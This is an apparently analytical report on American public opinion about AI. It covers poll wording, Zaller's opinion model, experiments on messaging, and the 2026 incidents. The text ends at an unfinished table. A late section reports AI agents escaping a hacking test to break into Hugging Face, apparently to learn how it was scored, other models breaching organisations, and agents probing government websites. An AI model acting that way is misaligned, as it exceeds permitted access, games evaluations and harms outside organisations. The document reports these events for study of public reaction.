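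A campaigner could truthfully claim that nearly two-thirds of Americans want a pause, and her opponent that only a fifth do, because support depends on the alternative offered. Both would be leaving out that most people rank standards first, a ban second and no rules last. The answers to the three forced-choice questions are consistent with this ranking, which is a reason to take them seriously. Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when it was data centres with safety requirements and other guardrails.

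AIPI gave the standards option an advantage by describing standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. AIPI notes in its own report that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. Respondents who chose standards over a ban may have assumed the standards would work, and might have preferred the ban if they had known that nobody can yet guarantee this.

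The Future of Life Institute's best-known result needs a similar check. Sixty-four per cent wanted companies either to delay superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely or never to build it, which are very different positions. For AI at the level of human experts, the institute reports the two shares separately, with 17 per cent saying never and 40 per cent saying not until it is proven safe. Most people in these two groups would therefore accept expert-level AI if it were proven safe.

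### Would Americans give up their lead over China?

In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans. The poll presented five versions of the argument that the US should build powerful AI before China does, and Vox reported that a majority rejected each one. For example, 67 per cent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14 per cent disagreed. Yet CBS News, also working with YouGov, found in September 2026 that most Americans wanted the US to develop AI faster than China.

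Americans may have become more competitive about AI in the three years between the polls. But the questions could produce both results without anyone changing their mind. The 2023 question included a downside of the restriction it described, while a question about being faster than China doesn't mention what people might have to give up for the lead. Ruth could say yes to both, since she would like strict limits on AI and would also like her country to be ahead. To learn which people like her care about more, a pollster would have to present the same trade-off in opposite forms to random halves of a sample. For example, the pollster could ask one half about limits that risk the lead and the other half about a lead that requires looser limits.

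### Who paid for the poll

A sponsor can get a helpful number without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to ask. TechNet's 55 per cent optimism was about the effect of AI tools on people's own lives, and the ABC News poll showed that people are more positive about this than about AI's effect on society. An industry group therefore has an obvious reason to ask about people's own lives, while a group that wants tighter regulation has one to ask about society.

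The AI Policy Institute has its own views on AI. Its director told Vox in 2023 that leaving society's direction to technologists was in an important way "extremely undemocratic". The institute wrote the 2026 questionnaire itself, but it also published the full wording and results, including the sharp drop in support for a ban. To defend its polling, it cites a 2023 check in which YouGov repeated some of its questions with identical wording and got similar answers. That is good evidence that its panel is reliable, but not that its wording is neutral, since a slanted question would be just as slanted when YouGov asked it.

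A poll's name is sometimes more misleading than its questions. After the midterms, the advocacy group Climate Power publicised an "exit poll" by Hart Research that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). This poll was separate from the exit poll the television networks used.

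### Taking a side and caring about it

The networks' exit poll of November 2026 helps to separate what voters think about AI from how much they care about it. ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC, MS NOW and the Associated Press all used the same survey by the research firm SSRS (Bandoian, 2026, *National News Networks Rely on The Voter Poll by SSRS*). It covered about 75,000 voters before election day and about 25,000 more at polling places, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. With so many respondents, chance error is tiny, and the main doubts are about the questions.

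Seventy-six per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to NBC figures cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But only 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. CNN's early figures for the two answers also added up to 56 per cent, but CNN described the item as AI *and* data centres. A voter who feared losing her job to AI and had no opinion on data centres could have given either of those answers.

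Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said a majority of voters had called data centres "a top issue". That overstates the result, because voters could call every issue a major factor. About nine in ten did so for corruption and for the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026).

Another question made voters choose a single top concern. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN's results: 39 per cent chose the economy, 32 per cent democracy, 14 per cent immigration, 8 per cent health care, 4 per cent foreign policy and 3 per cent crime. These add up to 100, so AI was apparently not an option, and the results are not evidence that it mattered little to voters. Blue Rose Research's longer list is more informative. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th out of its 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance over the previous year than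 any other.

The networks' reports also differ on how much harm voters expected. CNN reported that 57 per cent expected AI to do mostly harm and 24 per cent mostly good, while NBC reportedly put the first figure at about two-thirds. Both used SSRS's survey, so different samples can't explain the gap. The networks updated their results during election night, but a revision of about nine points would be large. Leaving out everyone who chose neither answer would raise CNN's 57 per cent to about 70, which is too high to match NBC's figure. The cause of the gap is unclear, so it is safer to say only that a majority expected mostly harm.

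### Checks for any AI poll

- Find out who paid, who did the interviewing and how. ABC News (2026) requires all three before it will consider reporting a survey, and a reader can do the same.
- Read the question itself, along with every answer on offer. If there was no "not sure" or middle option, assume that some people picked a side because they had to.
- Ask what the alternative was. "Sixty-three per cent support a ban" means little until one knows that the other choice was no regulation.
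- Turn any agree-or-disagree statement around. If many people might plausibly agree with the opposite as well, treat the figure as too high.
- Check that the respondents were people, and whether the pollster chose them at random. When Pew Research Center repeated three of its surveys with AI-generated respondents, the results were poor, especially for Republicans and Black adults.
- Estimate the margin of error by dividing 1 by the square root of the number of respondents, then add about a third for weighting. For 1,000 people this gives roughly four points. For a subgroup, use the number of people in the subgroup.
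- Judge a trend only from the same question by the same pollster. Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is not the same as too fast, since a delighted investor could say it too.
- To see whether an issue will move votes, look for a question that made people rank it against other issues, and check that AI was on the list.

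## How do people form opinions about AI?

People often work out what they think about AI only when a pollster asks, using whatever comes to mind. The political scientist John Zaller built a general theory of public opinion on this idea in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. His receive-accept-sample model is useful for studying opinion about AI because it separates hearing a message, accepting it and recalling it later, and different things can go wrong at each step.

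### The receive-accept-sample model

The model rests on four assumptions, which Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, quotes for students at MIT:

- Reception: the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely she is to come across messages about it and understand them.
- Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions (their lasting values and loyalties), but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
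- Accessibility: the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, meaning a reason to lean one way or the other, the faster it comes to mind.
- Response: people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

Attention to politics therefore has two opposite effects. It makes people more likely to hear a message, but also better at rejecting one that doesn't suit them. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that she hears it times the chance that she accepts it once she has heard it. Here are some invented numbers for a message that conflicts with people's predispositions:

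| Attention to politics | Chance of hearing it | Chance of accepting it | Chance of changing one's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

People who pay moderate attention to politics change their opinions most. Inattentive people mostly keep theirs because they never hear the message, and very attentive people because they hear it and reject it. A poll of final opinions can't distinguish between these two reasons. *The RAS Model* therefore examines first who received the parties' messages and then who accepted them in Canada's 1988 election, which was fought mainly over free trade with the United States.

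A different message could reverse the order. Suppose an AI accident is such big news that nine in ten people hear about it, however little they follow politics. If the inattentive have a 0.8 chance of changing their minds once they hear the news, their overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, far above the 0.45 for the moderately attentive. A disaster would probably produce this pattern, while a Senate hearing on AI would probably produce the first one.

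The last step, sampling, explains why the same person can give different answers without having changed her mind. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, has accepted six considerations about AI, two favourable (it writes her letters and fixes her formulas) and four unfavourable. If a question brings two of the six to mind at random, both will be unfavourable 40 per cent of the time and both favourable 7 per cent. In the remaining 53 per cent, she will think of one of each and be torn. The order of questions affects her answers because it changes these odds.

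### Elite cues

Many people adopt the position of a politician or commentator they trust because there are more issues than they can study. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) illustrates this with a 2008 survey of American voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 63 per cent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11 per cent of those who wanted to stay. A position on Iraq doesn't imply one on the climate, so party leaders seem to have packaged the two opinions together. But Zaller concedes that well-informed people might have reached both opinions by reasoning from their own values.

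A 2021 study by Castelo and Ward found that conservatives distrusted AI more than liberals did, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried about it than Republicans. This also hints that people take cues from party leaders, whose positions can reverse in five years, since people's basic values rarely change that quickly. But Democrats may have decided for themselves that an industry close to Trump deserved less trust.

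Twenty years later, Zaller still thought the model was sound but that he had exaggerated the power of leaders. One reason is that leaders often choose their positions by guessing what voters will come to want. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls showed no public commitment to defending it. Something similar is happening with AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, is spending an initial $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about AI, according to the Associated Press's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Public worry will partly shape the cues from this research, so if Democratic politicians and voters later agree, that won't prove that the politicians led the voters.

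The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. Surveys could therefore show a wide gap between the parties on AI that has little effect on elections.

### What happens when a politician takes a side?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why parties had not turned AI into a polarising issue. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, before AI became a major campaign issue. Few people knew much about it. The survey asked whether chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or through an intelligence that replicates the human brain, and offered the chance of a small payment for a right answer. Only 24 per cent correctly chose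 prediction. Random guessing would have produced about 33 per cent, so many people seem to have had a wrong idea of the technology rather than none. Still, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition.

Those are the figures for people who read no political message. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement by a fictitious politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

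| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

People's policy views moved towards the statement they had read, and those who had initially disagreed with it moved most. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. People who read a balanced or optimistic statement also became relatively more likely to choose a balanced petition over a one-sided one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces both mobilisation and polarisation, which would give politicians a good reason to avoid the subject.

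That conclusion is too broad. The pessimistic statement, the one a politician would use to rouse people against AI, did not reduce willingness to sign. Willingness was also a poor guide to action, since almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign but only about 3 per cent did. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. Some groups did become more polarised after reading a statement, including people over 65 and those whose jobs are highly exposed to AI.

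The experiment also left out much of what produces polarisation in Zaller's model. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so practically everyone received it, whereas many would have missed it in real life. Because the politician was invented, apparently without a party label, participants couldn't use party loyalty to decide whether to resist the statement. A Republican who agreed with the pessimistic statement might have rejected the same words from Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor. The results are good evidence that people will listen to arguments about AI when they don't know the speaker's party, but much weaker evidence about what happens once the parties have taken sides.

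The effects on policy views didn't last either. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups. Zaller's accessibility assumption predicts this, since a statement that was once fresh in people's minds would have had to compete with two months of other news, including Trump's election and the fall of the German government.

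### News and fiction

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested whether people react differently to news about AI than to news about other science. In March and April 2024, they gave 1,491 American adults three short texts, on language, medicine and romantic relationships. A random half read about AI: the GPT language models, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other half read about how babies learn language from rhythm, an mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each advance.

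People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in relationships. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and by a common rule of thumb a gap of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Nearly the whole gap in medicine came from women. Of the factors measured, fear accounted for the most of the gap in language, lower excitement in medicine, and doubts about the benefit to humanity in relationships. These explanations are tentative because people rated their trust and feelings at the same time, so either could have influenced the other.

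The experiment can't show that AI news makes people trust AI less, because everyone read a text and there was no baseline group. The texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. One relationship text described Replika, a product for lonely people, while the other described a scientific finding about the brain chemistry of love. Someone might distrust a commercial substitute for a partner whether or not it ran on AI. The medical texts make the fairest comparison because both described tools against cancer, and they produced by far the smallest gap. General distrust of AI may therefore be much weaker than the gap for relationships suggests.

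In Zaller's terms, news about AI detecting cancer and news about people's romances with chatbots supply opposing considerations. A reader who has accepted both will answer a question about "AI" more or less favorably depending on which comes to mind first.

Fiction could work in the same way. Someone who never reads about AI has probably seen a film in which machines turn on their makers. They may well remember it when a poll's wording suggests thinking machines, as Monmouth's did. But films could also make real warnings sound like fiction, and therefore less credible. None of the experiments in this section tested fiction, so it is unclear which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter.

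### Using AI and knowing about it

First-hand use can make people more favourable to AI, at least briefly. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. Everyone did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

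ChatGPT users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the other group to see AI as good for people like themselves and good on balance. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. Their fear of losing their own jobs did not rise, although they became more supportive of government-funded retraining. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

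The experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of users and non-users. But the sample excluded anyone who had never opened an account, and the whole survey typically took only 28 minutes. The chatbot was also a 2023 model. When Haslberger and colleagues asked people at the end what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work, the ChatGPT users wrote slightly more about the technology's limitations and slightly less about job losses. (The researchers discarded 37 answers from this group because ChatGPT had probably written them.) If the chatbot's limitations reassured people, the same exercise with a 2026 model might alarm them.

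The British result is compatible with the American polls in which use and worry rose together. Using AI might make someone a little more favourable towards it while everything else she hears makes her much less favourable. Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger plan to compare the two influences directly in *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*. They will show 3,000 people in each of two countries, the United States and Germany, videos of expert forecasts and of a simulated encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor, to learn which changes views on social policy more.

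Knowledge is harder to study than use, because researchers can't easily assign people to become experts. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several surveys in which knowledge of AI was associated with approval of it. In Germany, people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. In the United States, graduate students in computing were more positive about AI than the general public. People familiar with AI were also more likely to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons. These findings don't show that teaching people about AI would make them view it more favorably, since people who like computers are more likely to study them. The exception for weapons also suggests that familiarity doesn't lead people to approve of every use of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, knowledge was associated with concern as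 well as excitement.

### Existing trust in institutions

Most people can't check claims about advanced AI themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. In a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults, Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI was related to people's general trust in science and to whether they thought a new technology should be delayed until there is good reason to believe it is safe. Their paper also reviews earlier research, which found that people who trusted scientists and technology companies to act responsibly were more supportive of AI development. Those who trusted technology companies also preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

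These are correlations, and general optimism may lead a person both to trust institutions and to like AI. But most adults had a view of scientists and large companies long before they had one of ChatGPT, so the older attitude plausibly shaped the newer one.

Whether trust makes people more favourable to AI depends on what the trusted person says. Ruth distrusts AI companies and would discount a chief executive who promised that AI was safe, but she might well believe an engineer who resigned in protest. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded within a day, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Many voters probably first heard Coxon's warning from a politician, and a Republican who distrusts Democrats might have rejected it just because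 a Democrat passed it on.

### Will AI become a partisan issue?

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing streams of messages. In this version, AI would polarise voters only if the leaders of the two parties sent conflicting messages for long enough that voters who follow politics learned which position belonged to which party.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Democratic leaders call for AI to slow down and Republican leaders call for it to speed up. A very attentive Democrat has a 0.9 chance of hearing each message. She accepts her own party's message with probability 0.9 and the other party's with probability 0.1, so she has a 0.81 chance of hearing and accepting the case for slowing down and a 0.09 chance for speeding up. These figures are reversed for an attentive Republican, so their opinions move apart. An inattentive voter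 of either party has a 0.2 chance of hearing each message. She doesn't know which party it came from, so she accepts either with probability 0.8. She therefore has a 0.16 chance of hearing and accepting each message, and on average her opinion doesn't change. If leaders of both parties sent the same message instead, the opinions of their attentive supporters would move in the same direction.

Committed partisans usually follow politics most closely, so polarisation should appear among them first. Pew's figures since 2023 fit this, because the views of moderates in both parties have hardly changed.

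Democratic leaders are now sending a fairly consistent message on AI. Days before the midterms, Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that Democrats had bought $4 million of advertisements about AI against Republican incumbents in close House races, although Battiston and colleagues had thought that worry about voters' reactions would keep parties quiet. After the party's victory, Senator Chris Van Hollen made AI part of his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership. He wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, plans several AI bills and wants a ban on superintelligence, according to McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority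 for congressional Democrats*.

President Trump is sending the opposite message. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that he recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings. If every prominent Republican agreed with him, the conditions for polarisation would be in place.

Republican politicians disagree about the dangers of AI. In September, after Trump had dismissed those dangers as a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took them seriously, as relayed in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, whom many expect to run for president again, has distanced himself from Trump's position. Even Vice President JD Vance said in a speech at Samford University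 that AI could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to AiF's *Вэнс*, a Russian news report. He added that superintelligence could bring either great prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on what Americans decide. Republicans who follow politics closely therefore hear both messages from people they trust, and can't use party loyalty to choose between them.

Data centres look even less likely to divide opinion along party lines. Global Times' *US political divisions cloud AI industry outlook* (2026) cites a count in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules or restrictions on data centres. Those 32 almost certainly include Republicans. Democratic voters do care more about the issue. MeriTalk reports that in NBC's exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor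 in their vote. But the Democratic data analyst David Shor told a party conference in November that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation.

The parties will probably divide over only some AI questions. The pace of development and federal limits on advanced systems are the most likely to become partisan issues, because Trump and Democratic leaders already disagree on both. Keeping AI under human control is less likely to become one, since few politicians would campaign against it.

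Whether voters split on AI along party lines depends largely on whom the Republicans nominate for president in 2028. A nominee who shared Trump's enthusiasm would show Republican voters that their party favours developing AI quickly, while one who spoke mainly about wage slavery would make the difference between the parties less clear. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, already sees clear dividing lines among the front-runners, but these will polarise voters only if the candidates' views differ by party. Some voters may not follow their leaders. Zaller came to believe that leaders have little power over many opinions that don't rest on ideology, and a Republican translator who has lost half her clients to AI may be hard to persuade of its benefits.

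## Do warnings and accidents change public views of AI risk?

Warnings of catastrophe usually make people somewhat more worried about AI, at least for as long as an experiment lasts, but there is much less evidence that they move people to act. Someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone and still never write to her congressman. Someone else who has been worried for years might sign a petition because a neighbour asked her to. Studies that measure only worry or only action are therefore weak evidence about the other.

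### Do warnings persuade people?

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Randomly chosen groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

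Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

People who are new to the subject seem easiest to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their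 estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This is weak evidence about the public. The speaker co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend a talk on whether AI could kill everyone are unusual. (In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance at 5 per cent.) Another 40 people completed only the first questionnaire, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the true effect was smaller. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts fits Zaller's model, in which well-informed people are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found only a slight rise in concern among AI experts who read articles about AI safety, too small to distinguish from chance.

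Concrete stories may persuade better than general warnings. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did.

The consultancy Engagious found something similar by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a message. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described how OpenAI's agents had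 escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack and many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing catastrophe as fearmongering.

Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it also changed other arguments in the script, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole effect. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could end the world to win their support for rules that would make this less likely.

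### Do warnings make people act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 screens, each with four randomly chosen messages. On each screen, they picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

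The method, called maximum difference scaling, shows which messages people prefer but not how many people any of them would move to act. If a message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as the most motivating 300 times and as the least motivating 200 times, its score in the simplest version of the method is (300 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.1. Since every screen produces one "most" and one "least", the scores average about zero however good the messages are. One of the six themes therefore had to rank first and another last, whether all of them would have moved people to act or none would.

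Three messages per theme is also very few. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, was so unpopular that it lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher too.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that they can't relate to their own lives. The experiment measured none of these, and the paper concedes that it has no direct evidence of them at work in messages about AI. Some of its own results fit them poorly:

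- Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. If people avoid thinking about death, something else must explain that difference.
- People aged 65 and over with adult children were among the most responsive to messages about jobs. Many of them have presumably retired, so they were probably thinking of their children's or grandchildren's jobs. People without children ranked the children theme second. Concern for others explains both results better than personal experience does.
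- Exponential growth bias could make extinction seem far off, but it should do the same for mass unemployment, which also depends on AI improving quickly.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't find extinction likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it well below present harms, and the reaction of Engagious' focus groups to a real incident suggests that the earlier warnings had lacked plausibility.

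People's accounts of what would make them act also may not predict what they do. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, for example, far more people said they would sign a petition on AI than signed it. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cast doubt on their best-performing theme, because people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

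Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested the link between attitudes and action by having chatbots try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. In the second of their two studies, people who had these conversations were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. But the approaches that most changed people's opinions of a petition did not produce the most signatures. For example, supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

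Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across the eight in the second it was 0.18. These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions. By the standard formula, the first is compatible with any true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second with an even wider range. The results therefore don't prove that attitudes and action are unrelated, but they do make it risky to choose a message for a petition drive because it changed opinions in a survey. They also suggest that warnings of extinction could fail to convert sceptics and still help mobilise people who are already afraid.

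In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran the most relevant trial, with 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one or more harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about the trial, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. The trial also measured real signatures on a petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter of participants had signed by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

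Extinction came last in both countries, which is some reason to believe the result. The top theme differed, though, as job losses came first in America but were middling in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme. The index also measures willingness to act, not action, and the post doesn't break down signatures by harm. It compares the 300 people who joined a London march against extinction risk with the 1,800 who signed a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre, but marching takes much more time than signing a petition.

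### The AI incidents of 2026

From July to September 2026, the public heard of several incidents in which AI systems did what people had warned about. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

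Polls show little change in Americans' basic fear of AI. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62 per cent of registered voters, in a poll that ended on 5 October, thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025. Among all adults in the August 2025 poll, 58 per cent feared for humankind's future and 20 per cent did not, according to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*. A differently worded question in May 2023 produced a similar figure, with 61 per cent thinking AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

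The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of Americans thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's had the same margin, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

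Many other polls from that autumn can't show whether views changed because they have no earlier round to compare with. In October, ABC News found that more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems than of any other harm. That is consistent with a reaction to the summer's hacking, but people have long feared hacking, and it might have ranked first in June too.

The share of people who feared losing control stayed level, even though at 62 per cent it still had room to rise. In August 2025, more than a fifth of adults neither agreed nor disagreed that AI could risk humankind's future, and some of them could have been persuaded. But fear could also have intensified without changing the share, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure intensity: a woman who was mildly uneasy in 2025 and terrified in 2026 would have said yes both times.

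Not having heard the news may explain the August results, since most of Engagious' participants hadn't, but it is a weaker explanation for October. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some were probably exaggerating, and a person can follow the argument about a slowdown without knowing what happened at Hugging Face. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly everyone missed a story that had reached the election campaign.

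A third possibility is that AI began to matter more to voters without anyone changing their position on it. The exit polls suggest that AI and data centres mattered to many voters in November, but they include no comparable figure from before July. By January 2026, Blue Rose Research had already found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue, so the incidents can't have started that rise.

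Opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats may also have cancelled each other out. Trump dismissed the dangers as a hoax while Democrats were taking up the issue, and Pew's average has hidden such shifts before. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the others, and comparing each party's answers in the two Reuters/Ipsos polls would be an easy check.

Voters' stance is unlikely to change much in either direction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work at that foundation, describe such concern in their paper as steady at around 60 per cent, and Reuters and Ipsos found the same. The 67 and 36 per cent figures probably come from different questions.

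### What nuclear power and genetically modified food suggest

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), adds that such an event is rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events changed the political agenda most where an organised group was ready to use them. Environmentalists played this role after oil spills, but there was no comparable movement for hurricanes, even though they often did more damage.

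By this standard, the Hugging Face attack was a weak focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but it damaged computer systems rather than people, and the details emerged over several weeks. The suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, which news reports in August 2025 linked to a chatbot, was much easier to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the famous open letters and summits on AI risk, and rose only with the coverage of such deaths. The rise shows that people were paying attention, though not that they took action.

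Polls on nuclear power go back further than polls on AI. CBS News and Gallup have asked Americans about nuclear power for decades, and the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* has asked the Japanese. The European Union's Eurobarometer has also polled people about genetically modified (GM) food.

| Case | Public opinion | Policy |
|---|---|---|
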